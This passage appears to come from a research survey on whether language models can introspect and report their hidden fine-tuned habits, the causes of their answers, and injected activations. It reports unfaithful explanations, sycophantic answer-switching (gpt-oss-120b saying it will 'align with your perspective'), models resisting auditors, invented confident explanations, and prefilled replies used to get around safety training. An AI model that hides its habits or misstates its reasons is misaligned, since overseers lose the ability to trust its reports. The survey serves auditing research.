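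An outside test found even greater variation. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* applied an introspection adapter to seven fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden habits. Depending on the habit, the share of correct reports ranged from none to all. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its reports described a specific habit the model didn't have. An auditor reading one of the adapter's reports would have no obvious way to tell whether it was correct.

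A method proposed alongside that test trains a new adapter for each model, using the model's own fine-tuning data. It first computes the average difference between the model's activations on that data and on ordinary prompts. The adapter is then trained to keep the activations close to this direction while the model answers questions about itself. Another loss term discourages the model from acting out the habit, since a model that has learned to switch to French might otherwise answer in French instead of saying that it switches. The method detected all seven habits and roughly halved the rate of false reports. However, it requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Anyone with the data could just read it, although the reports also revealed broad misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the examples.

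One problem is that adapters memorise their training data. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) trained an adapter on 520 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. After 300 steps, the adapter had been trained on each model about 18 times and could reproduce the descriptions almost perfectly. Its performance on AuditBench peaked around then and declined slightly afterwards.

Creating more fine-tuned models is expensive, so Boëlle and colleagues made new ones by averaging the weights of existing pairs:

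$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\theta_j$$

The AuditBench experiment used $\lambda = 0.5$, which averages the two models. Averaging two models fine-tuned from the same base usually produces a model that shows something of both habits. If one model describes everything as a frozen lake or a statue and the other mentions people whose surnames begin with M, the adapter learns to report both habits for the average. The 520 models yielded 16,778 such combinations without further fine-tuning.

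Correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 15% to 20%. About four in five reports still didn't identify the habit. Adapters can fail on models trained to resist them. LoRAcles, too, are prone to inventing habits, according to their developers, and they detect only the most prominent changes.

### Changes that nobody intended

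In all of this work, researchers implanted habits they had chosen. They labelled each training model with the habit they meant to teach, even if the model didn't learn it. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' models never showed the intended habit in testing, but leaving a group of these out of the adapter's training made no clear difference. Developers more often worry about the side effects of training. For example, fine-tuning a customer-service model on harmless conversations can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

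Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters to report such side effects. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, and tested them and their base models on 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful compliance. For each category $c$ of harm, the correct report depends on the measured change in the average score $e_c$:

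$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M)$$

If the average for requests about cybercrime rises from 1.4 to 2.1, the right answer is that the model has become riskier. The answer here depends on what the model does, whatever its developers intended. The adapters learned to give such answers for models they hadn't seen and for categories of harm left out of their training.

Yoshida and colleagues also point out a weakness in the usual design. In the formula for a layer with an adapter, the reporting term $\Delta W_A\,x$ depends only on the layer's input $x$. In higher layers, $x$ already includes the effects of fine-tuning on the layers below, but the adapter never receives the difference made by fine-tuning separately, so it can't compare the fine-tuned computation with the original one. In their alternative, the adapter in each layer takes the original output $W_0x$ and the fine-tuning's contribution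 $\Delta W_i\,x$ as two inputs and learns how to combine them. On average, this version classified the changes more accurately and wrote better reports.

The drawback of this improvement is that the network that writes the report differs more from the model people will use. A standard adapter adds its output to the fine-tuning's contribution, whereas the new adapter's output replaces that contribution.

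## Can a model say what caused its answer?

A model that can describe its habits may still be unable to explain one particular answer. An adapter might reveal that a medical model tends to agree with users, but a doctor who doubts a diagnosis wants to know whether that tendency produced it. Checking whether it did requires a counterfactual test.

### Planting a hint and taking it away

In the most common version of this test, researchers add a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. Then they delete the hint and ask again. If the model answers B with the hint and A without it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the model answers B both times, an explanation that credits the hint is wrong. A fair test needs both kinds of case, because a model that always credited the hint would get a perfect score if the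 test only included cases where the hint mattered.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used planted cues to show that models' written reasoning can be unfaithful. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, say the models interpreted evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed settled in advance. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested other kinds of explanation and found that their faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

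Newer models also misstate causes that researchers didn't plant. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Adam Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

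The repeated sampling matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this instead of treating a single run as conclusive. One changed answer could be due to chance, but a fall from 30 to 4 is far too large for that.

Even a well-run test can miss a cause if another cause is enough to produce the same answer. If two hints both suggest B, deleting just one may not change the answer, even though the model relied on them.

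### Useful explanations with the wrong threshold

Two studies led by Harry Mayne seem to reach different conclusions about how good models' explanations are. In the earlier one, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain a prediction by changing the case until they would have predicted the opposite. For example, a model that predicts high risk of heart disease for a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 might say it would have predicted low risk at 110. Giving the model the changed case in a new conversation shows whether this is true.

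The researchers also wanted to know the smallest change to a case that would have changed a model's answer. They had each model judge every case in three small datasets, which contained every combination of a few features, such as a house's floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

Models that were simply asked for a counterfactual usually changed the case enough to reverse their prediction, but they changed it much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet on average it overshot by 16%, 42% and 50% of the full span of the three datasets. When it had to turn a house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little. On the income dataset, the share of counterfactuals that reversed the prediction fell from 97%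 to 36%. Unstable predictions don't explain these failures, because when the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

The later study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model. A second model sees a case, the first model's answer, and a new case that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

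$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, so the score is 0.30. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

The two results are compatible because the tests require different levels of precision. An explanation that mentions age and blood pressure helps a reader guess which changes might matter, even if the model can't correctly state the blood pressure at which its answer would change. A patient who wants to know how far their blood pressure would have to fall to change the model's answer shouldn't rely on the number it gives.

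Some explanations did much worse than the average. For 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predicting models made a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Scores averaged only 0.06 on such dilemmas, compared with 0.43 on predicting diabetes. Models' inconsistent answers account for some of the shortfall, but not most of it. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every case would have scored 0.78, while the explanations scored 0.36.

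The study's evidence for self-knowledge is more modest. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, the originals scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements. All the replacements came from other model families, so the similarity objection applies here too.

### Training models to admit what influenced them

Hase and Potts tried to improve explanations by training on this kind of prediction. In their method, counterfactual simulation training, a model reasons in writing about a question that contains a hint, then answers it. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence accurately, making up to ten attempts to get a correct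 prediction from the simulator. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

Their score for hints combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches (TPR) with the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags (FPR):

$$G = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

With gpt-oss-120b on a set of logic problems, training raised the first share from 12% to 87% and kept the second share below 3%. If the second share was 3% both before and after training, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.92. A simulator that flagged every answer would score zero.

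The training makes a model report the influence but doesn't remove the influence. In one test, the question was whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the user suggested that it wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that it was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered that it wasn't wrong.

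Hase and Potts summarise the improvement as 35 points with hints but only 2 points on more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The two figures come from separately trained models and different measures, with plain accuracy used for the general changes, so they don't show a single model losing its gain. The researchers had also selected general changes on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, which made prediction harder, but 2 points is still a very small gain. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning. Training also did little for hints that argue against an option, where Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57%.

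Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had more success at transferring the skill, though with older models and much simpler explanations. They masked each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the model's prediction, then trained the model to name that word. When Tulu-2 13B judged whether tweets were positive or negative, masking the word it named changed its prediction 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. The highest possible score was roughly 30%, which is how often masking the most influential word changed the prediction. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks, such as rewriting a sentence to reverse the model's own prediction.

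### Finding causes in real conversations

Hints are convenient because researchers know the cause in advance, but a developer usually starts with an odd response and doesn't know what caused it. Karvonen and colleagues built the CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) system for such cases.

CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question to test whether a response shows it. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how much the rate of the behaviour changes. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs roughly one or two dollars.

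One investigation used a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds the result down and adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, it can return any whole number from 2 to 11. When asked to explain a script containing this function, Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

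In the other experiments, the model was wrong about 57% of the time with the names `upper` and `lower`. The error rate stayed at about 73% when a comment explained what the inputs really did. Showing the function without the rest of the script made no real difference either, so the misleading names were evidently the main problem.

Karvonen and colleagues take up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard those in between. Renaming the inputs changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labelled true. The wide gap between the thresholds makes chance labelling errors less likely, since a rate near 50% measured on 30 responses has a standard error of about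 9 points. The false claims are also fairly plausible, because they come from hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing.

The labels depend only on measured rates, so they will still be right even if the investigator misunderstands why an edit worked.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to judge these claims about themselves. A model sees its own response, followed by a claim, and answers only "Yes" or "No". Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 claims based on Claude's investigations. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from about 40,000 claims based on its own investigations, so its improvement can't come from a stronger investigator's knowledge.

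Both models got better at judging claims from new investigations, including ones based on PETRI, an automated tool that puts models through alignment-related scenarios. They also got better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although none of the training targeted hints. *Would this change your answer?* presents this as the first such training shown to transfer to an entirely new setting, although Doi and colleagues had already found signs of transfer to new tasks and new forms of explanation.

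The researchers also gave the same transcripts and claims to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either Qwen model. On the new investigations, the trained models' ROC-AUC, the ranking score used earlier for IntroLM, was within 0.03 of Claude's. When the researchers restored the claims that their quality filters had removed, the trained models scored slightly higher than Claude, by 0.015 and 0.033. A model trained on tens of thousands of examples about itself could therefore predict the effects of edits about as well as a stronger model that had only read the conversation.

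Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access using cross-prediction with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they trained both models on the same 23,944 claims about it. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

This result conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who used the same pair of models to predict how removing a hint from an exam question would affect a model's answer. Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama's predictions about Qwen. To be exactly right, a prediction had to include the new answer, which favours the model that would give that answer. But Qwen also did better at judging only whether its answer would change, scoring 87.0 against Llama's 70.5. When the models predicted Llama's answers instead, Llama had no such advantage.

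Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or may need more data to appear when the behaviours are so varied. Response length may matter too. An answer to an exam question is a single token, while most of CHIVE's claims concern long responses, which are much harder to simulate. Repeating the comparison with claims about one-token answers would test whether length matters.

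### Why free explanations did worse

A yes-or-no prediction has limited value because anyone who can name the edit can usually try it. Asking a model why it did something would be more useful if the answer revealed a cause nobody had suspected. Karvonen and colleagues trained separate versions of the two models to give such explanations, using reports from the same investigations. Each report listed the likely causes, the experiments supporting them, and the hypotheses that the experiments had ruled out.

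One test used posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, each followed by the user's opinion. The table shows how often a model reported that this opinion had influenced its verdict, both when the opinion had changed the verdict and when it hadn't.

| | Yes or no, opinion mattered | Yes or no, opinion didn't matter | Free explanation, opinion mattered | Free explanation, opinion didn't matter |
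|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 100% | 100% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes when asked whether removing the opinion would change its verdict, but almost never mentioned the opinion when asked for its reasons. Users can't learn from either answer whether the opinion affected a particular verdict. Training on yes-or-no claims taught the model to distinguish cases where the opinion changed the verdict from cases where it didn't, but training on free explanations mostly taught it to mention the opinion. The larger model did learn to make this distinction in its free explanations. Its accuracy across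 this test and a similar one with exam questions rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Claude's 64%.

On new investigations, five other models tried to judge CHIVE's claims after reading a conversation, with or without the trained model's explanation. The explanations helped the weakest readers and misled the strongest. Strong readers could already judge most claims well from the conversation alone, so only a very good explanation could help them. But the trained models wrote confident, specific accounts of which edits would change their behaviour, many of which were wrong.

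The training reports may be part of the problem. Unlike a yes-or-no label, which is a measurement, a report is the investigator's interpretation and may be incomplete. The reports also contain experimental results that the model has no access to, such as an error rate of 57% under different names. A model trained to write such reports may learn to invent plausible results. This is a guess, but it would explain the confident mistakes.

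The contrast with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* probably comes from the difference in tasks. Its models explained judgements about cases with a handful of listed features, while CHIVE selects strange behaviour in long, messy conversations. Even in those conversations, when a single phrase had triggered the behaviour, trained models mentioned it more often than untrained ones, although the same system had produced both the training data and the test.

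### Reading the activations instead

If a model can't explain its answer, its activations might still reveal the cause. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations it receives as input. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary words. Karvonen and colleagues tested both, along with a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into labelled features. In their test, Claude Opus 4.8 judged claims about Gemma 3 27B and could use one of the tools up to five times per claim.

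None of the tools helped. Claude's ROC-AUC was 0.814 with the conversation alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims about Gemma. Claude had to infer the link for the rest, and the descriptions sometimes misled it. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video platform Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers,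 and xqc is one, so Claude concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

Similar tools have helped auditors find implanted habits. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow habit often leaves traces in its activations that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, and the activations represent it along with many other things. Better tools for reading activations may be able to pick out the cause. The experiment also excluded tools that alter activations, because altering them comes close to running the test whose result Claude was supposed to predict.

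### Explanations that keep up with the model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues found in *Introspective Coupling* (2026) that when training changes a model's behaviour, its explanations can change to match, even when the records of its behaviour are out of date.

They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its response would change if someone removed a particular part of the prompt. In one task that part was a hint in an exam question, and in another it was an instruction introducing a story about a personal conflict. In the third, it was a description of the user's role, which might affect whether the model refused a request. The researchers recorded the correct answers once, from the original model $M_0$, and never updated them. They trained the new model $M$ to minimise

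$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_M(e|q)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_{M_0}(y|x)\,\|\,p_M(y|x)\right)\right]$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the recorded explanation $e$ for each question $q$. The second penalises changes in the model's ordinary responses $y$ to prompts $x$. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If $M_0$ gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and $M$ gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09.

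The penalty limited the change in behaviour but didn't prevent it. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. The recorded explanation, that removing the hint changes the answer, is then no longer true. When the recorded explanation no longer fitted the trained model's behaviour, the model favoured the correct explanation over it 79% of the time for hints, 82% for personal conflicts and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, behaviour changed much more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

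Coupling seems to require that the explanations used in training match the model's current behaviour closely enough. To test this, the researchers replaced the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share were correct for the model at that moment. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct, but at 60% or below the model explained neither its old nor its new behaviour well.

Another of their experiments fits that threshold poorly. They trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which matched Qwen's behaviour in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% after training on explanations of its own behaviour. The kind of error may matter as well as the number of errors, since the wrong explanations were random in the first experiment and true of another model in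 the second. Guo and colleagues also found evidence against their hypothesis when they varied the speed of training, and they call their account incomplete.

One of their checks is close to the test that the similarity objection calls for, because the outsider is a nearly identical model. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the behaviour and explanations of the already trained model. The copy predicted the trained model's explanations correctly 78.5% of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than the trained model did. But the copy's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted the trained model's. We would expect this if each model works out its own answer without the hint and reports that. Whether or not this counts as introspection, it keeps a model's explanations accurate as its behaviour changes, which is part of Li's causality condition.

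The researchers also copied activations from one exam question into another, at many layers and positions, and measured the effects on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model with coupling and 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty, which suggests that coupling makes the answer and the explanation share more computation.

The explanations also changed when other training changed the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers added nonsense questions to the training data, with answers the model could only memorise and no explanations. The model still correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answers to these questions 90.5% of the time. In another, they added conversations written in a warm, empathetic style, which tends to make models more sycophantic, and the explanations shifted with the behaviour. A developer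 could use this to notice side effects of training without collecting new explanations each time.

It isn't clear how far this extends. Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty when training Qwen3-8B on CHIVE's claims, but the model's predictions didn't improve. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and they specified in every question which part of the prompt the model should consider.

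## Can a model detect changes to its own internal activity?

A model can give a correct report about itself without reading its current activations. It may call itself risk-seeking because it learned that description in training, and it may predict its next answer by doing the task a second time. A reporting component that can't read the rest of the network has to rely on recall and guesswork. Both fail when a change inside the network appears in neither the training data nor the prompt. Researchers have therefore altered models' activations partway through a run and asked the models whether they noticed.

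### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* introduced the best-known version of this test in late 2025. Lindsey first needed a direction in the activations for each of 50 random words. To get the one for "dust", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations $a_{\text{dust}}$ at one layer just before it began to answer, and subtracted the average $\bar{a}$ for other words:

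$$v_{\text{dust}} = a_{\text{dust}} - \bar{a}$$

The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common. A new prompt then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one. While the model read the end of this prompt and wrote its answer, the software replaced the state at layer $\ell$ with

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_{\text{dust}}$$

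where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. The prompt doesn't mention dust, and the weights stay the same.

A second language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed a detection and named the right concept, and if the claim came before the model mentioned the word. Without the last condition, a model could infer the injection from its own text. In one response, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then said that something was odd.

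Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way up the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed there was one. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, which is far enough below 20% to show that the injections caused the reports.

Detection depends on the strength of the injection. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its answer. When Lindsey injected "vegetables" too strongly, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes an injection influenced the answer even though the model denied detecting it, as when it wrote, after an injection of "ocean", that it detected nothing and that the ocean was calm. The model also described how the injected thoughts felt, but the experiment verified only the detection and the concept, so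 the model may have invented the rest.

The wording of the question matters too. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 gave answers that suggested awareness in 2 of 50 trials, so a developer couldn't count on a model to mention a change it wasn't asked about.

### Is the model just more likely to say yes?

It is less surprising that the model can name the concept than that it can detect the change. Pushing a network's activations towards "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, with or without self-knowledge. Detection is harder to explain this way because the model has to respond to the disturbance by answering "yes".

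A model could report detecting an injection only because injections make it more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming a detection would let it do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

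The first control counts answers rather than probabilities, so it could miss a general push towards "yes". Suppose the score for "no" is 5 points above the score for "yes" on the injection question and 12 points above it on an unrelated question. If an injection adds 4 points to "yes" in both cases, the probability of a yes rises from 0.7% to 27% on the injection question, but only from 0.0006% to 0.03% on the other. A researcher counting answers would notice the push only on the injection question. Comparing the scores directly would avoid this problem. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success at yes-or-no detection to this kind of general shift.

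### Words put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply for it, using a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model normally said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, before the forced reply. This time, Opus 4.1 often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason for it.

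Injecting a different, random word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to determine whether a word was its own. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway up the network, which is lower than in the first experiment, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

This is closer to what a model might do in ordinary use, because people do write parts of a model's replies to get around its safety training. But the result has a simpler possible explanation. Injecting the concept of bread while the model reads the sentence may just make the sentence seem like one that would bring bread to mind. The model would then be judging whether the word fits a distorted context, without needing any record of what it intended to say. However, Lindsey found that models could still copy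 the original sentence word for word during an injection, so the injection hadn't simply overwritten what they read.

### Where the ability sits in the network

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's internals, so Macar and colleagues looked for the detection mechanism in open-weight models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B. How often the model detected the injection varied widely by concept.

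They first tested whether a single direction in the activations explains detection, as it would if some concepts happened to point towards "yes". Their candidate was the average difference between well-detected and poorly detected concepts. When they replaced the well-detected concepts' component along this direction with that of poorly detected ones, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and replaced everything else, it fell almost as far, to 44.4%. So the direction matters, but much of the signal is outside it.

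Another of their tests takes pairs of concepts and adds "concept A minus concept B" in one case and "concept B minus concept A" in the other. If detection depended on one direction, these would push the model opposite ways along it, and at most one of them could trigger a detection. Both did in 23.3% of the pairs of well-detected concepts.

Macar and colleagues traced the rest of the process to two groups of features. The first group, the "evidence carriers", is in the layers just after the injection and responds to disturbances, with different features responding to different concepts. The second group, the "gates", is higher up and produces the model's default answer that it detects nothing. When the evidence carriers become active, they suppress the gates, and the model stops giving that default answer. MLP modules about 70% of the way up the network were necessary and sufficient for detection.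 Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

The circuit is missing from the base model, the version before developers train it to be an assistant. Base Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. To find out which stage of training produces the ability to detect injections, the researchers tested published snapshots of OLMo 3.1 32B. The model first distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Shenoy and colleagues also used DPO for their adapters. The researchers then retrained an earlier snapshot in several ways, each time on 5,000 examples.

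| Training | Detections minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Pairs of better and worse answers (standard DPO) | +14.4 points |
| The same, without comparing to a reference model | +12.8 points |
| The better answers only | −13.5 points |
| Shuffled pairs | +0.6 points |
| Reversed pairs | −21.8 points |

A negative number means that the model claimed injections more often when there weren't any. DPO data from any one subject area was enough to produce at least some of the ability, so it evidently doesn't come from examples about introspection. These results are consistent with a fairly deflationary explanation, in which DPO teaches the model a firm "no" and a large enough disturbance suppresses it. The evidence carriers make the process more structured than that, but the "no" they suppress is still a response learned in training.

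### Getting more out of the same network

Assistant training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which could hide detections. Earlier research had found that refusals depend largely on one direction in a model's activations. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, researchers can remove it by computing

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Removing the refusal direction raised the share of injections Gemma detected from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share it both detected and correctly named from 4.6% to 24.1%. The false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues call this last increase modest, which is fair when half of the trials contain an injection. But if someone had tampered with only one conversation in a hundred, about 92% of the model's alarms would be false.

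Adding a single trained bias vector to the model worked better. On concepts left out of the training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 55 points, with no increase in false positives. Like Shenoy and colleagues' single-vector adapter, the vector is the same in every trial, so the information about each concept must already be in the network.

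The right prompt can bring out some of this information without changing the network. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only during an earlier part of the conversation. The model denied the injection in its written answers. But when the researchers applied the output head to the states at each layer, they found clear signs of detection that weakened in the last few layers. Adding to the prompt an accurate explanation of how a model might introspect raised the model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

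In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about the same experiments, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that inaccurate and even poetic prompts also raised detection, so the accuracy of the explanation may not be what helps. Such prompts may work by making the model less inclined to deny having internal states.

Some researchers have instead fine-tuned open models to detect injections. *Can LLMs Introspect?* excludes these models because fine-tuning may create a mechanism for this one task, in which case the results would be little evidence of what models can do without fine-tuning.

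### The case against

Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, first released in May 2026. One is privileged access, which they define as the report depending on internal states in a way that the input alone couldn't replace. (The cost-based definition of privileged access instead compares the model with an outsider.) The other is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a state that represents something about another state, such as "my normal processing has been disturbed".

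The first condition rules out more than one might expect. Another group tested prompts that contradicted facts the model had learned, such as by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. It had some success, which they took as evidence that the model could introspect on its beliefs. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task, giving it only the initial representations of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

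| Level being predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

In every case, the classifier did at least as well as the model, without access to anything the model computed. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses something simple, such as how common the names are. The model could have used the same cue.

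Concept injection meets the first condition, because the input is identical with and without the injection. The second is harder to meet, because on every injection trial someone has altered the model's activations and the model is also in an unusual state. A model that could detect only the unusual state would get the same score as one that could detect the tampering.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished injections from normal trials about as well as Claude had, with very few false positives. But they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections.

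That result alone would be weak evidence, since a model told that it is obsessed with dust might reasonably consider "injected thought" the closer of two poor options. Stronger evidence came from the next version of the test, which added a third option, manipulation through the text. The models still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of interference. Llama was close to chance and favoured "injected thought", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found their circuit, largely reproduced the original result with two options but failed with three.

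Singh and colleagues wouldn't accept even a perfect score as sufficient. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a state exceeds some threshold. It might detect injections very reliably without representing its own states as such. They also accept that a system could really monitor its states without knowing where a disturbance came from. So the test with three options shows that these models' reports don't track tampering in particular, but it can't settle whether the models meet the second condition, which would take evidence from inside the network.

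### A year of replications

Shiller (2026) repeated existing experimental set-ups on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December by Eleos AI, a research group concerned with the welfare of AI systems. Shiller also tested alternative hypotheses to see how much of the evidence they could explain without introspection.

Models often deny having mental states because of how they understand themselves as AIs, and Shiller examined how these denials relate to correct answers. The denials can distort the test in either direction. Gemma improved when the refusal direction was removed, which suggests that a model may detect an injection but deny it out of habit. An injection may also weaken the habit without being detected, producing a "yes" that looks like a detection.

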